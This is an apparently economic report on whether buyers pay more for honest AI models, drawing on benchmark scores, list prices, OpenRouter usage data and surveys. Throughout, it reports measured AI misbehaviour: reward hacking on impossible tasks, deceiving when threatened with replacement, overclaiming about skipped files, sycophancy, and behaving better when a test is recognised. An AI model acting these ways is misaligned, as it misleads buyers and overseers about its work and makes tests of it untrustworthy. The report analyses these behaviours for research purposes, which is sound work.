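Bonás and colleagues also counted how often a model refused or objected in words but took the harmful action anyway. Models did this in 8.57% of the cases where they made substantive use of a tool. It is closer to a false report than simply obeying a harmful request, which is not dishonest in itself. The median shares for the four price groups, from cheapest to most expensive, are 8.8%, 1.0%, 2.8% and 1.0%. Three of the six models in the most expensive group never made substantive use of a tool in these tests, so they have no share, and a regression on this measure would have to leave out some of the best-behaved models.

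### Choosing an honesty score

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, subtracts the percentage of questions a model gets wrong from the percentage it gets right, with no penalty for declining to answer. In late 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score, at 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46.

The net score combines honesty with knowledge. Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right, so its score of 46 implies that it got about 22% wrong. When it did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about two-thirds of the time. Gemini 4 Carbon did so only 11% of the time, although its scores imply that it got fewer questions right, about 59%. A regression that already controls for capability should therefore replace the net score with this rate of wrong answers, which Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. However,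 a model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of zero. A wrong answer may also be a sincere mistake, so the rate measures how often a model answers when it should have declined, rather than how often it lies.

Ren and colleagues' test of lying under pressure measures dishonesty more directly. A researcher could match its scores to archived prices from the same period, but it covers only 27 models, which is very few for a regression that must also account for capability and differences between developers.

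Developers publish rates of reward hacking in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's (2026) card for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, covers reward hacking, honesty and the model's awareness of being tested. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the later card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for both models on tasks with no legitimate solution. On coding problems, Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 hacked 45%. With a prompt telling them not to hack, the rates fell to 20% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. On tasks done through a computer's graphical interface, the same kind of prompt reduced Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rate rose from 24% to 31.6%.

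The measured gap between two models can therefore depend on the prompt as much as on the models. Bonás and colleagues found an even larger effect when they removed instructions to consider ethics and refuse harmful requests, which raised the rate of harmful actions from 2.76% to 13.64%. Buyers get the honesty a model shows under their own instructions, which may differ from those in any published test. Comparing rates across developers is harder still, because each company can choose its own tasks and prompts.

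A rate also counts every hack equally. *Section 4a*, from the same summary, quotes Anthropic's statement that Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model so far but probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any of its models, because a more capable model can do more harm when it misbehaves. Buyers may similarly lose more from a false report on a month of work than from one on a small bug fix. A researcher could account for this by adding a term for capability multiplied by honesty, but that would require even more data.

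### Noisy scores and models that recognise tests

Random error in the honesty score makes c look smaller than it is. If 30% of the variation in scores is noise, the estimate shrinks to 70% of its true value. Controlling for capability makes this worse when the two scores are correlated, because the control removes some of the real variation in honesty and leaves the noise. If the correlation is 0.6, the estimate shrinks to

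(0.7 − 0.6²) / (1 − 0.6²) = 0.53,

or about half of its true value.

Error in the capability score can make buyers seem to pay for honesty when they don't. Suppose buyers pay nothing for honesty, one standard deviation of capability adds 1.00 to the log of price, and the correlation between true capability and honesty is 0.5. If noise makes up a fifth of the variance in the capability score, the regression will give honesty a coefficient of 0.125 per standard deviation. A model one standard deviation more honest would then seem to earn a 13% premium, but buyers would be paying for capability that the benchmarks missed. Contaminated benchmarks could have a similar effect. Zhu's results show how much contamination can change the price of capability while barely changing the ranking of models.

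The samples are also small. The four rates for impossible coding problems are all multiples of 2.5%, as they would be if each came from 40 attempts. At that size, the 7.5-point gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview would have a standard error of about 11 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

The number of models limits precision even when each score is accurate. Artificial Analysis had scored 86 models when it launched the current version of its knowledge test in October 2026. Zhu cites work by Demirer and colleagues that found wide differences in price among models of comparable capability. If log prices have a standard deviation of 1 after accounting for capability (a factor of about 2.7 in price), the standard error of c would be about 0.11 per standard deviation of honesty, even if honesty were uncorrelated with capability. A researcher could then distinguish an honesty premium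 from zero only if it were at least about 24% per standard deviation.

Pooling scores from several years would help only if the scores were comparable across years. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy when it moved to the current version, and most models' scores fell as a result. A researcher who combined the two versions without adjusting for this would wrongly conclude that models had suddenly become less reliable.

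Models that recognise a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use, which causes a different kind of error. If every model improved by the same number of points, c would not change. But suppose two agents misreport 10% and 2% of their tasks in ordinary use, and 3% and 1% in tests, and the more honest one costs $4 more. The true premium is 50 cents per percentage point, but a researcher using the published test scores would estimate $2. If two agents were equally dishonest in ordinary use and only the more expensive one recognised tests, the researcher would find a premium for honesty even though buyers of that agent get no extra honesty.

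This awareness varies between models. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 mentioned the possibility of a test more often than Opus 4.7 or Mythos did, although one set of tests showed the opposite. Anthropic therefore also observed the model in internal trial use and in simulations that it believed the model could not tell from real work. If developers published comparable rates from such settings, those rates would be better honesty scores than ordinary test results.

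### Three pairs of models

A simple comparison of prices and scores would be misleading, as a few pairs show. Anthropic's documentation implies an input price of $4 per million tokens for Opus 5.5 and $10 for Fable 5.1. Puter's *Claude API Pricing* gives $5 for Opus 4.6, and Finout, which sells cloud cost management software, puts Mythos Preview at about $30. The prices for the last pair are the blended input and output prices that Bonás and colleagues used.

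| Test | Cheaper model | More expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| Net score for knowledge (higher is better) | Opus 5.5, $4: 48 | Fable 5.1, $10: 46 |
| Impossible coding problems hacked (lower is better) | Opus 4.6, $5: 45% | Mythos Preview, about $30: 37.5% |
| Harmful action despite an objection (lower is better) | GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, $0.24: 8.9% | Sabiá-4, $3.25: 0% |

The more expensive model does better on two of the three tests. The second pair doesn't give a credible price for honesty, because Mythos Preview is also much more capable than Opus 4.6. Attributing the whole price difference to hacking rates would mean that each percentage point less hacking raises the price by 27%, or by 11% using the rates from the prompt that told the models not to hack. In the first pair, the same calculation would give honesty a negative price.

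List prices also contain less information than their number suggests, because companies often choose the same round figures. *LLM API Pricing 2026* (Laurent, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the same prices Anthropic charged for Fable 5.1. Many customers pay less than the list price. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic charged half as much for work submitted in batches. Agents often send the same long text to a model repeatedly, and developers charge much less for text they have stored from an earlier request. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a list price of $8 per million input tokens, twice that of Opus 5.5, but both models cost $0.20 per million tokens of stored text. Two buyers choosing between the same two models may therefore face very different price gaps.

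### When honesty improves and the price stays the same

Comparing successive models in one product line avoids some of these problems, because the developer, the brand and much of the service stay the same. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, it reported that the model was 65% less likely than its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7, to reward-hack by using shortcuts or loopholes on tasks especially prone to them. Anthropic listed both models at the same price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

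This shows that Anthropic did not charge separately for the improvement, but not that buyers placed no value on it. Sonnet 4 was also more capable than Sonnet 3.7, so the same reasoning would imply that buyers placed no value on capability either. In Anthropic's more expensive Opus line, Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.8 and 5 likewise all listed at $5 and $25, although Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports gains over Opus 4.8 in coding, computer use and long projects.

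A constant price can hide a premium because the market price of a given level of capability is falling. Suppose a developer replaces a model after a year with one that is half a standard deviation more capable, and charges the same. On Zhu's preferred estimates, the extra capability would raise the log of price by 0.28, while the general decline would lower it by 0.51. The new model's log price is therefore 0.23 higher than these estimates predict, which makes its price about 26% higher. Taking the capability estimates at face value raises this gap to 0.39, and also dropping the suspect benchmarks lowers it to 0.14. The gap might include a payment for honesty, but it would also include the effects of all other differences between the two models and any reluctance by the developer to change a familiar price.

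What buyers pay can also change while the list price stays the same. eesel AI's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* cites Anthropic's statement that Claude models from version 4.7 onwards split the same text into roughly 30% more tokens than Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models. The same document therefore costs about 30% more to process with Opus 5 than with Opus 4.6, even though the price per token is identical. That increase is larger than the smallest honesty premium that a regression on 86 models could detect. A finished task could still cost less with the newer model if it needs fewer attempts.

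Price cuts are no easier to interpret. At a blend of three parts input to one part output, Sonnet models up to version 4.6 cost $6 per million tokens, and AIMultiple puts Sonnet 5 at $4. If Sonnet 5 were also more honest, it would be worth more to a buyer who values honesty, even though its price was lower.

If a developer improves honesty without changing the price, it can gain only from customers who join, stay or use the model more. Old and new models often remain on sale together. Puter, for example, lists Opus 4.5 as still available at the same input price as Opus 4.6. A customer who switches between them pays the same for each input token, so the switch shows which model they prefer, but the list prices don't show how much better they think it is.

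## What switching and usage data show

Economists can use market shares to estimate how much buyers value honesty, even when honesty does not affect the price. If many people choose a model that costs more than an equally capable rival, they must like something else about it, but it is hard to tell how much of that extra appeal comes from honesty.

### Estimating demand from market shares

Economists usually start with a logit model, which assumes that each buyer picks the option with the highest utility. For AI models, the part of utility that buyers have in common could be

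V = b × capability + g × honesty − a × price + s × past use + u.

Past use is 1 for a buyer who used the model last month and 0 for anyone else. The last term, u, covers anything buyers notice but the researcher does not, such as speed or brand. Each buyer also has random tastes. Under the standard assumption about how those tastes vary, a model's share among buyers with the same history is exp(V) divided by the sum of exp(V) across all the options, including buying nothing. The log of the ratio between two models' shares then equals the difference between their values of V. Buyers would pay g / a for one more unit of honesty.

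Suppose two agents are equally capable, and the honest one costs $10 a month more. Among new customers who buy either, 65% choose the honest agent. The log of 65/35 is 0.62. If each extra dollar lowers V by 0.02, honesty must add 0.62 + 0.20 = 0.82 to V, which is worth 0.82 / 0.02 = $41 a month. A researcher who wrongly assumed that each dollar lowers V by only 0.01 would calculate $72 a month from the same shares.

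Such mistakes are likely because developers charge more for models that buyers like. A model with a high u tends to have both a high price and many users, so buyers seem less sensitive to price than they are, and the features they value seem worth more. To avoid this, researchers need price changes unrelated to what buyers want, such as those caused by a rise in the cost of renting chips. In a 1995 study of the car market, Steven Berry, James Levinsohn and Ariel Pakes used the features of competing cars for this purpose, since a car with many close rivals has to sell at a lower markup.

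Like list prices, honesty may be correlated with other qualities such as reliability, so the researcher also needs cases where honesty changed for reasons unrelated to those qualities. Such cases are much rarer than price changes.

Inertia can also be mistaken for satisfaction. Suppose 1,000 firms use a dishonest agent when a rival launches an honest one at the same price. Every firm would prefer the honest agent, but each month only 5% of those still using the old one review their choice and switch. After a year, 54% still use the dishonest agent. A researcher who didn't account for which agent the firms were already using would conclude that buyers would pay $8 a month more for the dishonest agent.

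Including past use in the analysis helps, but a firm that keeps an agent out of habit looks much like one that keeps it because it likes the agent. Researchers can learn more from people who have to make a fresh choice, such as new customers or users who lost their usual model when the developer retired it.

### Prices and substitution on OpenRouter

Most of the public evidence on usage comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one account. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that a buyer can switch models there by changing one line of text, and puts OpenRouter's traffic at 164 trillion tokens a week by October 2026. About half of the traffic that OpenRouter classifies is programming. OpenRouter made up roughly 1% or less of the market in 2025, and its data leave out people who use ChatGPT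 and similar apps directly.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) used this data to estimate how demand responds to price. Several companies often host the same open-weight model at different prices. Comparing those hosts holds the model fixed, which removes much of u. *State of AI* (2026), a study made with OpenRouter, instead compared prices and usage across different models.

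The results differ widely. Suppose greater honesty would increase a model's use by 10% at the same price. The last column of the table shows how much the developer could raise the price before losing that gain, under each estimate of price sensitivity.

| Prices compared | Fall in use when price rises 1% | Price rise that cancels a 10% gain in use |
|---|---|---|
| Across different models | About 0.06% | About 390% |
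| Across open models and their hosts on the same day | 0.55% | 19% |
| Across hosts and days for the same open model | 1.08% | 9% |
| Across hosts of the same open model on the same day, allowing for lasting differences between hosts | 1.11% | 9% |

Usage changes very little with price across models, which *State of AI* interprets as evidence that demand is insensitive to price. However, expensive models are usually better in ways that attract users, so the same pattern could appear even if buyers cared a great deal about price. Demirer and colleagues' estimate of the price response doubles when they compare prices only within a model, which suggests that this bias is large.

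The 9% figure is probably too low for a choice between different models. Two hosts of one model sell nearly the same thing, so a small price difference can move a lot of business between them. OpenRouter also directs some requests to cheaper hosts automatically, so part of the response to price comes from its software rather than from buyers.

This method can't value honesty by itself, because a model is about equally honest whichever company hosts it. A researcher could use the price response from hosts to check whether more honest models attract more use than their price and capability predict. But the price response comes only from open models. Closed models, which only their developers and licensed partners can offer, changed price in 1.8% of weeks, compared with 5.5% for open ones. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) adds that data collected from OpenRouter's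 website include list prices but not what each buyer paid.

Usage data also show which models buyers treat as substitutes. In a simple logit model of demand, a new AI model takes customers from every existing model in proportion to that model's market share. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, tested this informally by following daily use around three launches between January and April 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell at once, but use of GPT-4o and DeepSeek's model showed no obvious change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash grew quickly without visibly taking use from any of the models Fradkin compared it with. Later launches followed a similar pattern. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* summarises the work as showing that new models rarely draw demand from rival developers' users.

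So a realistic demand model has to let some buyers prefer one developer's models to another's. Under such a demand model, a more honest version of Claude would mostly attract people who already use Claude, so its developer would earn little extra from honesty in the short run, even if those users valued it highly.

Fradkin's comparisons assume that nothing else, such as a large app joining OpenRouter, affected demand at the same time. They also don't show why people stayed with Claude. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most popular model in two large coding apps, Cline and Roo Code, even though it cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4% on a coding benchmark, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have been better in ways the benchmark didn't measure, had a stronger brand, or worked better with those apps. Honesty is a less likely explanation,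 because Anthropic says this model reward-hacked much more than its successor.

That successor, Claude Sonnet 4, was more honest and cost the same. Demirer and colleagues found that after its launch, use of Sonnet 3.7 fell by nearly as much as use of Sonnet 4 rose. Many users therefore switched, but they may have done so only because Sonnet 4 was more capable. Demand for Sonnet 3.7 remained substantial, perhaps because some developers preferred it for particular tasks and others did not want to retest software that already worked.

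Several of these researchers have commercial ties to the market. Fradkin works at Amazon as well as Boston University, and Amazon has invested $8 billion in Anthropic. Two of his coauthors on the 2025 paper work at Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models and supplied some of the data.

### Why closed models kept most of the market in 2025

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found that closed models processed about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September 2025 and earned about 96% of the revenue. Open models scored about 90% as high as closed models on benchmarks and cost far less. In July 2025, open models were used 63% to 88% less than closed models with similar prices and scores, depending on which benchmarks and controls the regression included.

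The size of the price gap between closed and open models depends on which average is used. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that closed models cost around six times as much as open ones, but the average prices it gives, $1.86 and $0.23 per million tokens, differ by a factor of eight. Both the ratio and the prices come from Nagle and Yue. The ratio covers their full sample, in which open models cost on average 15.66% as much as closed ones, while the dollar prices are averages for the summer. Demirer and colleagues found a similar gap of 87% to 90% between open and closed models with the same benchmark scores, and *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, 2026) also puts it at about 90%.

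The 80% share is also less certain than it looks. Nagle and Yue found that open models' weekly share ranged from 15% to 30%. Demirer and colleagues state in one place that it stayed below 30% and in another that it reached 45% in August 2025.

Nagle and Yue's data can't show how much of the unexplained part of the price gap is payment for honesty. They list safety, alignment and hallucinations among the qualities that benchmarks may miss, but they also list other possible explanations for the gap: switching costs, the wish for a supplier that can be held liable, worries about foreign models, and ignorance of cheaper alternatives. Nagle is affiliated with the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software.

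The market has since changed quickly. Taboga estimated how much of OpenRouter's traffic went to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI:

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models from the four US labs (trillion tokens) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

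The 23% is not directly comparable with Nagle and Yue's 80%, which covers closed models from every developer. Still, the share in Taboga's own series fell by 39 percentage points in six months. It fell even though use of the four labs' closed models almost tripled, because those models received only 17% of the additional traffic.

Token share also differs from spending share, because prices per token vary. If closed models from the four labs still cost eight times as much per token as other models, their 23% of tokens would account for about 70% of spending. The true figure is probably lower, because some recent Chinese models cost nearly as much as American ones.

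If buyers chose the four labs in 2025 because they trusted those models to report honestly, the fall could mean that cheaper models had become more honest or that new buyers cared less about honesty. It could equally mean that honesty had never mattered much and cheaper models had become good enough at the work. A researcher would need comparable honesty scores for the main models in both periods to tell these explanations apart.

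A customer's decision to switch can at least put an upper limit on what it would pay for the qualities it gave up. Taboga cites reports that Lindy, a startup, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. Lindy therefore valued everything it preferred about Claude, including any extra honesty it perceived, at less than those savings.

### How often companies and consumers switch

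Large companies seem to change providers much less readily. In a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, 11% of enterprise teams had changed AI provider in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026) cites these figures as evidence that companies add providers instead of replacing them. It also cites a survey by another investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz, in which 81% of 100 executives at very large companies said their companies used or were testing at least three model families.

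A company that uses several providers at once, which is called multihoming, should find it easier to respond to dishonesty, since it can move work without signing a new contract. Demirer and colleagues examined records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service and found that about half of firms used more than one model in a given month by mid-2025, but most of those firms still gave over 90% of their use to a single model.

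Eleven percent changed provider, but the other 89% weren't necessarily satisfied with their provider's honesty. Some may never have checked it, and others may have found moving too expensive. A company can also respond to a dishonest agent by upgrading to the same developer's next model or giving the agent less work, and neither would count as changing provider. Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz in OpenAI, and both have invested in OpenRouter. Costa works for AIx4All and for HCLTech, an IT services company.

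*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American adults who used AI assistants in June 2026. The sample was weighted to match the age and education of AI users in the United States. Zou works at Profound, a company that sells marketing tools for AI search.

| Assistant | Used in the past month | Main assistant | Share of its users on a paid plan |
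|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 86% | 58% | 32% |
| Gemini | 77% | 25% | 18% |
| Claude | 34% | 7% | 34% |
| Copilot | 35% | 4% | 28% |

The assistants ranked differently on trust than on market share. Among people who ranked both, 59% trusted Claude more than ChatGPT, and 66% trusted it more than Gemini. Many people had never tried Claude, and a fifth had not heard of it, which explains this difference better than a preference for less trusted assistants.

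In Zou's survey, Claude was among the three most trusted assistants for 76% of its users, compared with 41% of people who had heard of it but did not use it. That gap of 35 points was larger than ChatGPT's, which was 24. Using Claude may have led people to trust it, or people who already trusted it may have been more likely to use it. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations because it took place at a single point in time.

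Trust in this survey is also not quite the same as honesty. Zou was mainly interested in whether people believed a company would handle sensitive information responsibly, and the survey's choice experiment put prices on privacy features and sponsored answers. Someone could reasonably trust a company with their medical history and still doubt its model's claim to have read a whole document.

The figures on paid plans also don't show a clear premium for trust. 34% of Claude users and 32% of ChatGPT users had paid plans, a gap small enough to be chance. Employers and schools paid for more of the Claude plans, and 25% of ChatGPT users paid for their own, compared with 23% of Claude users.

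People who regularly use two assistants provide better evidence, because they can easily move a task from one to the other. About 43% of Zou's respondents used different assistants for different kinds of task. Claude was the main assistant for 33% of those who used AI for coding, compared with 7% of users overall. This may be because false reports can do a lot of damage in coding, but Claude may also be more capable at it. A researcher could learn more by asking people who use two assistants which one they choose for tasks that are equally difficult but differ in how much harm a false answer would do.

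*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) found even more multihoming, with 82% of respondents using at least two assistants. However, its 388 respondents were unusually keen users, recruited mainly from online technology communities. ChatGPT users who had started with it rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than those who had come from a competitor. This may reflect habit, but people who have already left one assistant may also be harder to please. Invented facts were among the most common complaints about every assistant, so users notice at least some false answers, but the complaints don't show how much they would pay to avoid them.

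### Three events at OpenAI

A sudden change in a model can act as a natural experiment if users notice it and little else changes at the same time. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 nearly met these conditions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

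Before the launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one. Because A/B tests assign users at random, they avoid most of the problems with market shares. The results seemed to show that users liked the new model, according to an OpenAI passage quoted in Willison (2025). Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button.

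The test is some evidence that users preferred sycophancy at first, but not that they would pay for it. The public episode doesn't show much about payment either, because only about a tenth of monthly subscriptions come up for renewal in any three days, so most subscribers never had to decide whether to pay for the sycophantic model. OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, and those who complained in public may have been very different from the rest. They complained mainly about tone. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse, so people using the same update did not all get the same behaviour.

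Developers could learn much more from a longer test. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that developers who choose updates by A/B testing will end up with models that are good at keeping users, whether or not the models help them. The same data could show how honesty affects revenue. Suppose a more honest model reduced monthly cancellations of a $20 plan from 5% to 4.5%. The average subscription would last about 22 months instead of 20 and bring in about $44 more. That figure would measure the developer's gain rather than the value to the user. If the more honest model increased cancellations, the developer would lose money.

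When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users asked for it back, often because they found the new model colder, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. GPT-5 was now the default, so people who went back to GPT-4o had to select it. Inertia is therefore a less likely explanation for their choice than if they had kept using the model they already had.

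A free user who bought a $20 plan only to get GPT-4o back must have valued access to it at $20 a month or more. An existing subscriber who chose GPT-4o gave much less evidence of its value to them, since the same fee covered both models. OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as less sycophantic and less prone to false claims, so some of these people may have been paying for a less honest model. But GPT-5 also had a different writing style and new usage limits, and it automatically decided how much reasoning each question needed. OpenAI had already withdrawn the most sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April, and the users who had grown attached to the model may have missed its warmth rather than its willingness to agree with them.

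In early 2026, a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. Its supporters objected to a large political donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to the use of OpenAI's technology by US immigration authorities. The campaign gained support at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply models to the US Department of Defense after Anthropic had refused the department's terms. Someone could object to the company's behavior on these grounds and still believe everything ChatGPT told them.

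Cancelling a subscription also saves money, so it is not a payment in itself. A person who moved from a $20 ChatGPT plan to a $20 Claude plan gave up their saved history and whatever they preferred about ChatGPT, so their objection to OpenAI must have outweighed both. The effect of that objection is hard to isolate, because in February OpenAI also began testing advertisements in ChatGPT and retired GPT-4o again, and the dispute with the government gave Anthropic a lot of publicity. ChatGPT was still the main assistant for 58% of the people Zou surveyed that June, but measuring the campaign's effect would require comparable figures from before it began.

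## Comparing models when none is equally capable and more honest

If the most honest models are also the most capable, a high price or a large market share could reflect either quality. If they all come from one developer, the price or share could also reflect that developer's reputation.

The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) counted how often agents exploited loopholes while using software tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never did, and they completed 86.2% and 88.5% of their tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash had exploit rates between 0.6% and 0.9% and completed 76% to 82%. If buyers paid extra for the two newer Claude models, we could not tell from prices alone whether they were paying for honesty, capability or Anthropic's brand.

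### How missing capability distorts the estimate

Suppose the log of a model's price rises by c for each standard deviation of honesty and by b for each standard deviation of capability. If a researcher leaves capability out of the hedonic regression, the result is

estimated c = true c + b × d,

where d is the number of standard deviations by which capability rises, on average, with each standard deviation of honesty. If the true c is 0.10, b is 0.50 and d is 0.40, the estimate is 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.30. Buyers pay about 11% more for honesty, but the researcher would report 35%. If more honest models were less capable and d were −0.40, the estimate would be −0.10, and buyers would seem to want a discount for honesty.

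Adding a capability score to the regression removes this bias only if the score covers everything buyers mean by capability. The same formula applies to whatever the score misses.

The extra control also makes the estimate less precise. When honesty and capability have a correlation of r, the standard error of c grows by a factor of 1 / √(1 − r²), which is about 2.3 at a correlation of 0.9. With 86 models, the smallest premium a researcher could detect would be about 24% per standard deviation with no correlation and about 62% with a correlation of 0.9. At that correlation, the researcher would need about 450 models to match the precision of 86 uncorrelated ones.

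If the correlation were perfect, more data would not help. A similar problem arises if honesty does not vary among any one developer's models, because a regression with a separate constant for each developer then has no differences in honesty left to compare.

Capability and honesty can also be correlated because both rise with release date. Zhu found a rank correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date across 757 models. If honesty followed release date just as closely, and had no other connection to capability, the correlation between honesty and capability would still be about 0.77.

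### How closely honesty tracks capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether supposed measures of AI safety were measures of capability. It combined 26 chat models' scores on twelve capability tests into a single number for each model, then compared those numbers with the models' scores on safety tests. More capable models tended to score higher on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The rank correlation was 0.81, about as high as the correlation between maths scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. But more capable models were also more sycophantic, agreeing more readily with the user.

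The table shows how these correlations would affect the example above, where the true c is 0.10 and b is 0.50. It treats rank correlations as ordinary correlations, so the last two columns are approximate. In every row, a higher score means a more honest model.

| Honesty score | Correlation with capability | Estimated c without a capability control | Increase in standard error with the control |
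|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.96 | 0.58 | 3.4 times |
| TruthfulQA | 0.81 | 0.51 | 1.7 times |
| Calibration error | 0.20 | 0.20 | Almost none |
| Lying under pressure (MASK) | −0.60 | −0.20 | 1.2 times |
| Sycophancy | −0.67 | −0.23 | 1.3 times |

The Brier score and calibration error both compare a model's confidence with its results, and their rows show the correlation with accuracy on the same questions. The Brier score correlates so closely with accuracy because it also improves when a model knows more. The MASK row, from Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, uses training compute as a proxy for capability. The MASK score also counts a model as honest when it evades the question.

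All these figures come from models released in early 2025 or before. The correlation varies in size, and sometimes in sign, across more recent studies.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on hard questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. It looked for solutions that skipped the reasoning a question was meant to test, for example by guessing a formula and checking that it fitted. GPT-4.1 answered 10% of the questions correctly and used such shortcuts in 60% of its solutions, while Kimi K3 answered 47% correctly and used shortcuts in 12%. Across all eleven models, the results imply a correlation of −0.93 between accuracy and shortcuts, which would make honesty and capability almost impossible to separate. But among the seven most accurate models, the correlation is only −0.18. Most of the correlation across the full set comes from pooling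 strong models with weak ones that few buyers would consider for the same work. Researchers could avoid this problem by comparing only close rivals, but they would have far fewer models to compare.

In *SpecBench*, more capable agents had a smaller gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests. This gap partly measures capability, because an agent that honestly tries to build a database but cannot make its parts work together will also do worse on the hidden tests.

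*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that, when given a reason to deceive, more capable models generally deceived less in tasks with software tools, but they deceived slightly more in coding. The study gave nine models 1,532 tasks, each in a neutral version and a version that added a reason to deceive, such as a warning that a missed deadline could lead to replacement.

| Model | Tool use: deceived when given a reason | Coding: deceived when given a reason |
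|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 46% | 27% |

The Claude and GPT models had similar coding ability, so the differences in the last column are the kind a price study needs. However, the two Claude models behaved similarly, which makes it hard to tell whether users are paying for honesty or for the developer's other qualities. The ranking also depends on the task, since the GPT models were more honest in coding while the Claude models were at least as honest in tool use. Another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, judged which answers were deceptive and agreed with the combined verdict of human reviewers in 97 of 100 sampled cases.

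*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* reports a similar pattern in incomplete file reviews. More capable models within the Claude and GPT families were no less likely to mislead the user about files they had skipped. The three Claude models misled the user in 59% to 83% of incomplete reviews, and the three GPT-5.6 models in 90% to 96%. These ranges do not overlap, so a separate constant for each developer would absorb much of the difference in honesty.

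A single honesty score may be a poor guide to a model's behaviour elsewhere. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) ran four recent models on two other tests of reward hacking. Each model hacked 78% to 100% of the tasks in one test and at most 2% in the other. Likewise, *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that a model's hacking in one setting did not predict its hacking in another.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) offers some hope of finding models that are similarly capable but differ in honesty. Scores for epistemic honesty ranged from 0.31 to 0.81 across fourteen models, but almost all of them passed an easy test of reading facts from a short document, so differences in basic reading ability cannot explain the spread. The researchers declined to report a correlation between honesty and capability because the reading test was too easy to separate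 the models. A harder test might have revealed a strong link.

### When the capability score is wrong

Reward hacking can raise the benchmark scores used to measure capability. On the science questions, GPT-5.5 got 48.1% right and Kimi K3 got 46.9%. When Ren, Zhai and colleagues stopped counting answers that came from shortcuts, GPT-5.5 fell to 38.0% and Kimi K3 to 41.7%, which put Kimi K3 ahead. The adjusted scores are only estimates, since the automated judges missed 39% of the shortcuts that human experts identified and wrongly flagged 17% of the legitimate solutions.

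Honest models do not cheat on benchmarks, so they can score lower than dishonest models with the same true capability. Suppose each standard deviation of honesty lowers the score by 0.2 standard deviations. If buyers pay for true capability, dishonest models will sell for less than their inflated scores predict, which will make honest ones look expensive. A regression that controls for the benchmark score will then overstate c by 0.50 × 0.2 = 0.10, so a researcher could find an 11% premium even if buyers paid nothing for honesty. The bias disappears if buyers believe the inflated scores and pay accordingly.

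Hidden tests are a better control for capability. Every agent in *SpecBench* could score almost perfectly on the visible tests, so a capability score based on those would barely have distinguished strong agents from weak ones.

The opposite problem arises when honesty is part of the capability score. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, 5% of the company's Intelligence Index depends on a model's hallucination rate. A model that cut this rate from 67% to 11%, the difference between Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon, would gain 2.8 points.

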